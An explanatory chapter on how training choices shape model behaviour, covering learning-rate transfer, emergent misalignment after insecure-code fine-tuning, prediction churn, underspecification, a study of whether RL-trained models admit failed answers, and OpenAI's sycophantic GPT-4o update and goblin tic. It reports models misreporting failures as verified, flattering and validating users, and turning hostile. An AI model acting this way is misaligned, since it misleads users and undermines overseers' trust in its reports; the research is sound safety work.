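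*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for some of the failures. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much more closely than the weights do, and that this difference grows with width. In the paper's measurements on language models, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the weights of wide and narrow networks needed to change by the same fraction at each step.

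Whether they do depends on another hyperparameter, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once training has settled, the fraction by which the weights change is proportional to √(ηd), where d is the strength of the weight decay. If μP divides η by 16 and d stays the same, a wide network's weights change by only a quarter of the intended fraction. Multiplying d by 16 corrects this, and in the experiments the learning rate then transferred well. This is an instance of CACE, because a rule for one hyperparameter works only if developers also change another. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly provides a gentler start to training, and they largely reproduced its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

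Researchers still disagree about which parts of μP matter. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) stresses that μP gives a much higher learning rate to the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and finds that training is unstable if that rate is too low. Zhou and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for the embedding layer and other parts of their models and gained almost nothing over a single well-chosen rate. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, a transferred learning rate is a good starting point, but developers should still check it at intermediate model sizes.

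### Training length and emergent misalignment

A run can also converge smoothly and still produce a model with unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) investigated whether it depends on how long fine-tuning lasts.

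The researchers tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and a control copy on secure code. For the open models, they generally used two random seeds and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate training steps. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as power, violence and obedience to authority, with three completions per sentence. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The researchers evaluated more than a million responses across all models, seeds, learning rates, checkpoints and tests. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its control.

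Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. The table shows these seven runs. "Final gap" is the difference from the control at the end of the 40 training steps, and "last safe step" is the latest checkpoint at which the difference was not significant. "Skill learned" is the share of its final ability to write insecure code that the model had by that step.

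| Model | Seed | Final gap | Last safe step | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

The contrast was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which at step 8 had learned nearly all of the task and was about as well aligned as its control, but by step 40 was badly misaligned. Given a test sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, the control continued it by ending the friendship, while the model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, avoiding it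 meant keeping only 75% or 87%.

The quadratic loss suggests how a model could learn a task before it learns a side effect. Suppose the task depends on a direction with curvature 3, the side effect depends on one with curvature 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 8 steps, training has covered 94% of the distance to the minimum in the first direction but only 8% in the second. After 40 steps, it has covered 33% in the second. This is only an analogy, but it also shows why a lower learning rate can replace early stopping, since at low rates progress depends mainly on the rate multiplied by the number of steps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints that the researchers could use, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill.

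The 71% figure is somewhat generous because Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training for the first checkpoint without a significant difference, and a chance fluctuation could make a checkpoint look safe. This is a particular concern where the last safe step was 32 or 36, close to the end.

Early stopping also left several problems unsolved:

- On a separate test of truthfulness, 13 combinations of model and seed got worse. Early stopping avoided this in 11 of them, but in the other two the decline began before the model had learned much of the task.
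- All 12 open models became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, and early stopping never prevented this while preserving 90% of the training progress. Such advice is itself harmful, so the task and the side effect are hard to separate.
- When a prompt told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious or evil, or to write insecure code, 43–48% of its answers were misaligned. That was close to the 52–53% for the fully trained version and well above the 21–27% for the control. In this model, stopping early seems to have hidden part of the misalignment without preventing it.

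Other experiments also show that more training increases the risk, but they suggest that the task may be harder to separate from the side effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, usually found that misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. Financial advice may resemble the medical case more than the code case. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a method that constrains internal features linked to misalignment. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

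The choice of examples matters too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. When the study evened out superficial differences between the datasets without changing their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A conclusion about how many steps are safe may therefore not hold for a slightly different dataset.

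It may not hold for a different model either. After training on insecure code, only open models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned with both random seeds. A team that chose its settings on a small model, as μP encourages, could easily miss the problem. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B on one dataset was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so developers need to test the checkpoints of the run they intend to release.

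## The same training procedure, different behaviour

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three open models became misaligned with one random seed but not with the other. The seed, which determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples, usually has little effect on a model's accuracy. But it can change which cases the model gets wrong and how it behaves outside the usual test.

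### Prediction churn

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which a model and its replacement give different answers. It can be large even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose an old and a new spam filter each classify 90% of messages correctly. If they misclassify the same messages, they never disagree, and the churn is 0. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on the 10% that the old filter gets wrong and the 10% that the new one gets wrong, so the churn is 20%. If their errors are independent, the churn is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

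Such changes can confuse users and disrupt downstream systems. They also make improvements harder to confirm, as Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues explain in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). If a classifier is 90% accurate and its replacement is 91% accurate, the churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. To check whether the new model is better, engineers label cases on which the two disagree and count how often the new one is right. With a churn of 1%, the new model is right in every disagreement, and ten labels are enough. With a churn of 19%, it is right in only 10 out of 19. In a sample of 1,000 labelled disagreements, it would have to be right in 527 to meet the usual standard of significance. It would average 526, so even 1,000 labels would confirm the improvement only about half the time.

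Their method for reducing churn trains the new model on altered labels. Let the correct answer y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the old model's score, which is positive when it predicts +1. The new model learns to predict

αf(x) + (1 − α)y if the old model was right, and εy if it was wrong,

where α and ε are hyperparameters between 0 and 1. Suppose that both are 0.5 and the correct answer is +1. If the old model's score was 0.4, the new label is 0.7. If the score was −0.4, which is wrong, the new label is 0.5. This pulls the new model towards the old scores where they were right, and corrects old mistakes less forcefully than ordinary training would.

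The researchers also prepare the first version for later changes by training a chain of 30 models before its release. Each model is trained on a random 80% of the examples, with three to seven features missing. They use the altered labels to keep each model's predictions close to those of the model before it, and the released model's predictions close to those of the last model in the chain.

In tests on three datasets with three algorithms, the altered labels alone reduced churn by 14–46%, or 25% on average, and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Adding the chain raised the average reduction to 28%. Lower churn often made an improvement easier to confirm, but not always. On data from Twitter, the chance that 100 labelled disagreements would confirm an improvement rose from 42% to 87% with one algorithm but fell from 42% to 16% with another. It fell because the method removed a larger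 share of the new model's wins than of its losses.

A related technique is distillation, in which a new model learns to match another model's probabilities. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2022) shows that distilling from the old model is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn.

### Many models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models whose average loss on data from the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable. Testing on held-out data from the same distribution cannot distinguish these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developers get.

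A small change makes the furnace model underspecified. Suppose the two sensors share a faulty cable during the test period, so both show the same reading, z + e, where the noise e has a variance of 1. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the error. The error reaches its minimum of 0.5 when the weights sum to 0.5, however that sum is split between them. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays at its starting value, which depends on the seed. After deployment, sensor 1 fails and always shows the usual temperature.

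| Difference between starting weights | Final weights on sensors 1 and 2 | Error on held-out test | Error after sensor 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first seed, the model becomes useless, because it always predicts the usual temperature. With the last seed, the failure has no effect.

The ageing sensor in the original furnace caused an ordinary distribution shift. A single pair of weights fit the old records best, so every retraining on them would have produced the same model and the same rise in error. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures. One of their examples is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that did well on the test would have used it,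 and all of them would do worse on unmarked skin. When a problem is underspecified, some of the models that do equally well on the test fail and others do not.

The two problems have different remedies. To fix a structural failure, developers generally need different data or must accept a lower score on the old test. When the problem is underspecification, a suitable model may already be in F*, and developers need an additional criterion for choosing it. Using that criterion need not reduce accuracy.

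D'Amour and colleagues show how large the differences can be with a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and remains infectious for D days on average. While almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, follows

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If that growth rate is 0.1 per day, all the pairs below fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks.

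| Days infectious (D) | New infections per day (β) | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

In the simulation, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in training, even though the equations were exactly right. Real forecasters avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

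### Changing only the seed

To look for underspecification in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues retrained each one several times, usually changing only the seed. They checked that the versions scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests on behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. A wide spread of results on a stress test indicates that training does not determine the behaviour being tested.

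They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 50 different random seeds. The versions averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet two of them typically disagreed on 16% of the images, so churn occurred even though the data, features and hyperparameters stayed the same. They also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images. The stress tests used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, and distorted copies of the test images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in points in brackets.

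| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among ResNet-50 versions was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. But data shift caused most of the drop in accuracy, because every version did much worse on pixelated images, by 56 points on average. Underspecification accounts for the differences of a few points among the versions. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted which version would do best on distorted images.

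For medical imaging, the researchers made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The stress test used 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC varied more among versions on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the ordinary test (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that changed cameras might therefore need a new alert threshold for one version but not the other.

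Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also differed in accuracy on one of the tested skin types by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), although the researchers consider this result exploratory.

A study of acute kidney injury shows how such differences could affect individual patients. Its model estimates a patient's risk every six hours, using the records of about 700,000 US veterans. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning, and a sample at another hour often means that staff are worried, so a model can learn from the timing of a test as well as its result. D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. When they moved early-morning records to the evening, one version of the model stopped giving 1,700 warnings, and another, which differed only in its seed, stopped giving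 1,663. Only 646 of the lost warnings were the same in both versions.

Training the model without the time of day did not reduce its score on the ordinary test. A small added component could still predict the time of day from the model's internal values with 85% accuracy, so the training had not fully removed that information.

Language models vary in similar ways. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, again with different seeds. The resulting 100 models were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. But they differed in how closely their association of occupations with women matched the actual share of women in those occupations, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

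### Whether a model admits that it failed

Small differences have more opportunity to grow in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a model's honesty about its own failures. In the paper's main task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).

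A program can objectively check whether each answer is correct. When the model fails, it may report that it found no solution, submit a wrong expression without comment, or submit one with a statement that it has been verified. The admission rate is the share of failed answers that acknowledge the failure.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports, then applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of four problems. The reward depended only on whether an answer solved the task, not on whether it admitted failure.

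Across 20 runs of this procedure with different seeds, the solve rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, while the admission rate ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. If the models with the lowest and highest admission rates each failed on 600 of 1,000 problems, the first would leave about 440 wrong answers unacknowledged and the second about 60. The solve rate would not help a developer choose between them, because the two rates were practically uncorrelated across runs.

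Reinforcement learning increased the variation in admission rate between runs more than it lowered the rate itself. The starting model had a rate of 0.68, and ten runs ended above that and ten below. The standard deviation across runs grew from 0.06 after 15 training steps to 0.19 after 300.

Part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted admissions. Their main detector looks for phrases such as "unable to find", so a model that changes its wording can seem to have stopped admitting failure. With their broadest detector, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113, which is still more than twice that of the solve rate. They also chose test problems on which the starting model admitted failure, but the admission rate varied just as widely on 80 other problems.

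### Rounding errors and random words

Changing the seed changes many things at once, so Feng and colleagues next kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided its work. Each training step uses 32 answers, which the computer can process all at once or in smaller batches whose results it adds up. In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same total.

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The table gives the result of one complete training run for each batch size.

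| Answers per batch | Solve rate | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

These results show that rounding alone can change the outcome of a training run, but not that any particular batch size makes a model more honest, since the batch sizes could rank differently with another seed. Repeating a run with the same batch size on the same type of chip gave exactly the same result all five times. Switching from an Nvidia B200 chip to an H200 changed the admission rate from 0.79 to 0.20, with a similar solve rate.

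The differences are small at first. In one check, a single training step from identical weights was run with two batch sizes, and the two updates pointed in almost the same direction and differed by about 2%. But a slightly different model will eventually choose a different word in one of its answers, which can change that answer's reward, the next update and all later answers.

The outcome can still be undecided halfway through training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, with the same problems in the same order. Only the random choice of words in the model's answers differed. By step 300, the admission rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.88. This was the widest range in eight such tests, half of which measured the rate of a meaningless code sentence instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 0.10, about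 half the standard deviation among the 20 full retrainings, so the earlier part of training usually determines part of the result.

### Why some behaviour varies more

A control experiment suggests that the instability is not specific to admissions of failure. The researchers added the phrase "Thanks for the question" to a random half of the fine-tuning examples, so that nothing in a problem indicated when to use it. The reward did not depend on the phrase. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs.

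They then ended every prompt with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and used the phrase in all the A examples and none of the B examples. The reward still did not depend on the phrase. This time 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training, and the other was more than 99% correct. Reinforcement learning can therefore reliably preserve an unrewarded behaviour if the earlier examples specify exactly when it should occur.

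But how clearly the examples specify a behaviour is only part of the explanation. The researchers also replaced the admission of failure with one of two arbitrary sentences. The final frequency of "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf" ranged from 0.59 to 0.94, while that of "Roses are red, violets are blue" ranged from 0.10 to 0.91. Both sentences served the same purpose, so their wording must have affected how well they persisted.

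Another possible explanation is that training penalises honesty. Admissions occur only in failed answers. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, training makes the failed ones less likely, along with any admissions in them. But removing this effect did not measurably reduce the spread between runs, and it lowered the solve rate by about six points.

Much of the variation between runs seems to arise at the point where the model could start to admit that it failed. In the fine-tuning examples, an admission starts a new paragraph. The researchers stopped failed answers after the last attempt, inserted a paragraph break and let the model continue. The average admission rate rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.16 to 0.07. Adding a message that the answer was wrong had no consistent further effect. A model that doesn't admit an error may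 therefore be able to do so, but the experiment doesn't show whether it had detected the error before the paragraph break was inserted.

### A penalty for drifting

The most direct remedy is to reward admissions. To do this, developers need to know in advance which behaviour they want to keep and be able to score it reliably. The remedy also fails if the model has completely stopped producing the behaviour, because training can only reinforce answers that the model gives.

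Feng and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss when the model drifts from its starting point, the version that came out of fine-tuning. For each token in an answer, the penalty is proportional to

β(eʳ − r − 1), with r = ln(p₀/p),

where p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives the token, p is the current model's probability, and β is a hyperparameter that they set to 0.04. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. If training has halved the probability, the expression after β is 0.31. The penalty applies only to failed answers in the correct format, so the model remains free to change how it writes successful ones.

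The table compares runs with and without the penalty. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs.

| Model and task | Spread without penalty | Spread with penalty | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, Countdown | 0.19 | 0.09 | −6 points |
| 1.5 billion weights, shortest path through a grid | 0.35 | about 0.10 | −8 points |
| 7 billion weights, Countdown | 0.28 | 0.09 | +7 points |

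The penalty made admissions more consistent in all three cases, but it reduced the smaller model's ability to solve problems. Part of its benefit comes from slowing the training. Without a penalty, the smaller model reached a similar solve rate on Countdown at step 150, when the spread was 0.14. By this rough comparison, slower learning accounts for about half of the fall in spread from 0.19 to 0.09.

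The drawback may be hard to avoid. The penalty had no measurable effect when applied only to the end of an answer, where an admission would appear, but it may have been too weak there because that part contains few tokens. Applying it to the failed reasoning gave nearly the full benefit and the full drawback. The model also has to change that reasoning to solve more problems.

For the larger model, the average admission rate rose from 0.32 to 0.80, and the share of failed answers that it presented as correct fell from 27% to 14%. The improvement in its solve rate is less certain, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13 points, and comes from a single task. The penalty can only preserve what the starting model does, so if that model rarely admitted failure, the penalty would help keep admissions rare.

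Cormier and colleagues' method also pulls a new model towards an old one, but it copies the old model's scores where they were right. Feng and colleagues apply their penalty where the model is wrong, because the reward already determines what a successful answer looks like but not what a failed one looks like.

### Larger models and longer training

Most of the evidence comes from small models. The table gives the ranges for each group of runs without the penalty. The last column is the standard deviation of the admission rate divided by that of the solve rate.

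| Model and task | Runs | Solve rate | Admission rate | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, Countdown | 20 | 0.34–0.49 | 0.26–0.90 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, 1 billion, Countdown | 20 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.07–0.90 | 7.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, shortest path | 20 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.00–0.99 | 7.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, Countdown | 19 | 0.15–0.56 | 0.00–0.77 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, Countdown | 8 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.06–0.63 | 2.2 |

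For the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the solve rate also varied a lot, so these runs are weaker evidence that honesty is especially unstable. The largest model was prompted to report failures, not fine-tuned to do so, and its results suggest that the variation does not depend on that fine-tuning. Several other models, including versions of Gemma and Phi, did not show the same wide spread in smaller checks, usually with three runs each. Another reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, gave admission rates between 0.67 and 0.81 over eight runs.

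Step 300 is also an arbitrary place to stop. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5-billion-weight runs to step 600, the admission rates measured by the main detector were 0.04, 0 and 0. So some of the spread at step 300 may come from differences in how quickly the runs were losing the behaviour. But admission rates in five runs with the 7-billion-weight model still ranged from 0 to 0.92 at step 600.

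Seeds also made a large difference in an experiment with a model of 120 billion weights. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model for dangerous advice, to test ways of confining the resulting misbehaviour to prompts that contain a special marker. One method taught the model beforehand to associate harmful behaviour with the marker. When this earlier training covered three kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment on prompts without the marker stayed near its minimum for every seed. With each narrower version, misalignment spread to unmarked prompts for at least one seed.

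In a variant that also rewarded following instructions, instruction-following improved steadily and consistently across seeds, while misalignment varied. This resembles the contrast between solving and admitting in Countdown, but the cause may differ, because O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the dangerous advice as well. Their result shows that a seed can matter in a much larger model, but not that unrewarded behaviour varies most.

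Feng and colleagues recommend measuring any behaviour that matters for safety across several retrainings. Twenty training runs are affordable for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the developers of a very large model may be able to pay for only one. In that case, they have to repeat the test every time they retrain the model. Even if they reuse the same data, hyperparameters and seed, training on a new type of chip could produce a model that solves just as many problems but reports far fewer of its failures.

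## Changes to training rewards at OpenAI: flattery and goblins

Feng and colleagues used the same reward in every run and still got models that differed in honesty. When developers change the reward itself, they can also affect answers they didn't mean to change. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such cases. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Later that year, its models began to mention goblins more and more often.

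### How several rewards become one

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its chat models. Developers fine-tune a base model on good answers written by people or other models, then apply reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The signals are based on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights help determine how the finished model behaves.

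OpenAI has not published the weights or the formula that combines the signals. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. Suppose that there are only two signals, a main one and one for user approval, and that a is the weight on approval:

total reward = (1 − a) × main score + a × approval score.

A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight a and the main signal has weight 1 − a, the frank reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3a and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3a. The flattering reply has the higher total when a is above one third.

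| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 | Frank |
| 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.690 | Frank |
| 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.705 | Flattering |

Moving the weight from 0.30 to 0.35 therefore reverses the outcome, although neither reply's total changes by more than 0.015. The last row also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. If the weight starts at 0.25 and two teams each propose adding 0.05, either change passes a test on its own because the frank reply still wins, but both together raise the weight to 0.35 and the flattering reply wins.

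At a weight of 0.35, the flattering reply's reward is only 0.01 higher, but long training can turn a small margin into a large difference in behaviour. Replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe natural selection, is a simple model of this. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how patterns of reasoning grow during reinforcement learning, uses an extended version. In the basic version, training multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(kG), where G is its advantage in reward over the alternative and k is the amount of training. Suppose k is 300 and the model initially gives each reply half the time. With a weight of 0.30, G for the flattering reply is −0.02, and its share falls to 0.2%. With a weight of 0.35, G is +0.01, and its share rises to 95%.

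A real chatbot would change less abruptly, because the threshold differs from prompt to prompt. On some questions, users also like the frank answer, so flattery would not earn a higher reward however heavily approval was weighted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Developers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model for each update. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

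The result was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

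In OpenAI's "early assessment", changes that had looked beneficial individually may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

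The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries had a simpler explanation, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. All three explanations are compatible with the invented example, in which the weight on approval passes a threshold. But none of the accounts describes retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would be the direct way to measure how much each change contributed.

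### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The model generally did well on the test questions. The safety checks that could block a release focused on harm done by malicious users. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

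The trial on users was an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others keep the old one. Users liked the new version, and four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily than to the other candidates. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because an A/B test measures thumbs-up clicks, preferences and usage, which are much the same things that the new reward encouraged. In the invented example, switching to the flattering reply lowers the main score from 0.8 to 0.6, but a test that measures approval would show a large improvement, from 0.5 to 0.9.

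OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought that the candidate model, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, part of the company had identified the problem before the release, and better detection alone might not have prevented it.

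Both accounts say that managers then relied on the good figures rather than the impressions of a few testers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

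The earlier version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and that these included GG. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole model, so OpenAI could not use one to remove only the flattery.

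This also limits how much harm we can attribute to the April update. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But in March, before the update, Altman and other company leaders had already begun to receive messages about unusually intense conversations, and the withdrawn version was in use for only a few days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

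OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality block a release, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model, and consider early trials with volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its first statement had also said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

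Commercial pressure works against such reforms. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he circulated goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that judges updates partly by how often people return still has a reason to give weight to user approval.

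### A taste for goblins

In the April statement, OpenAI also promised to offer several default personalities, so that one style would not have to suit everyone. It later offered a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also created a reward signal to encourage this style in training.

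OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to that signal. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar with them, and staff began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, so nobody was especially worried.

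The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of its responses. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. A fashion picked up from the internet would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

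The system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this but not why the habit kept growing. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the rewards for answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy signal tended to score answers with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

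Comparing answers to the same task is a sensible control, because some tasks call for goblins anyway, but it does not show that the signal rewarded the word itself. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. In that case, goblins spread because they often accompanied the playfulness the developers wanted. Goblins would become more common in training either way, but removing one word from the reward would not stop other playful tics from replacing it. OpenAI did find other tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

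### From one personality to all of them

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

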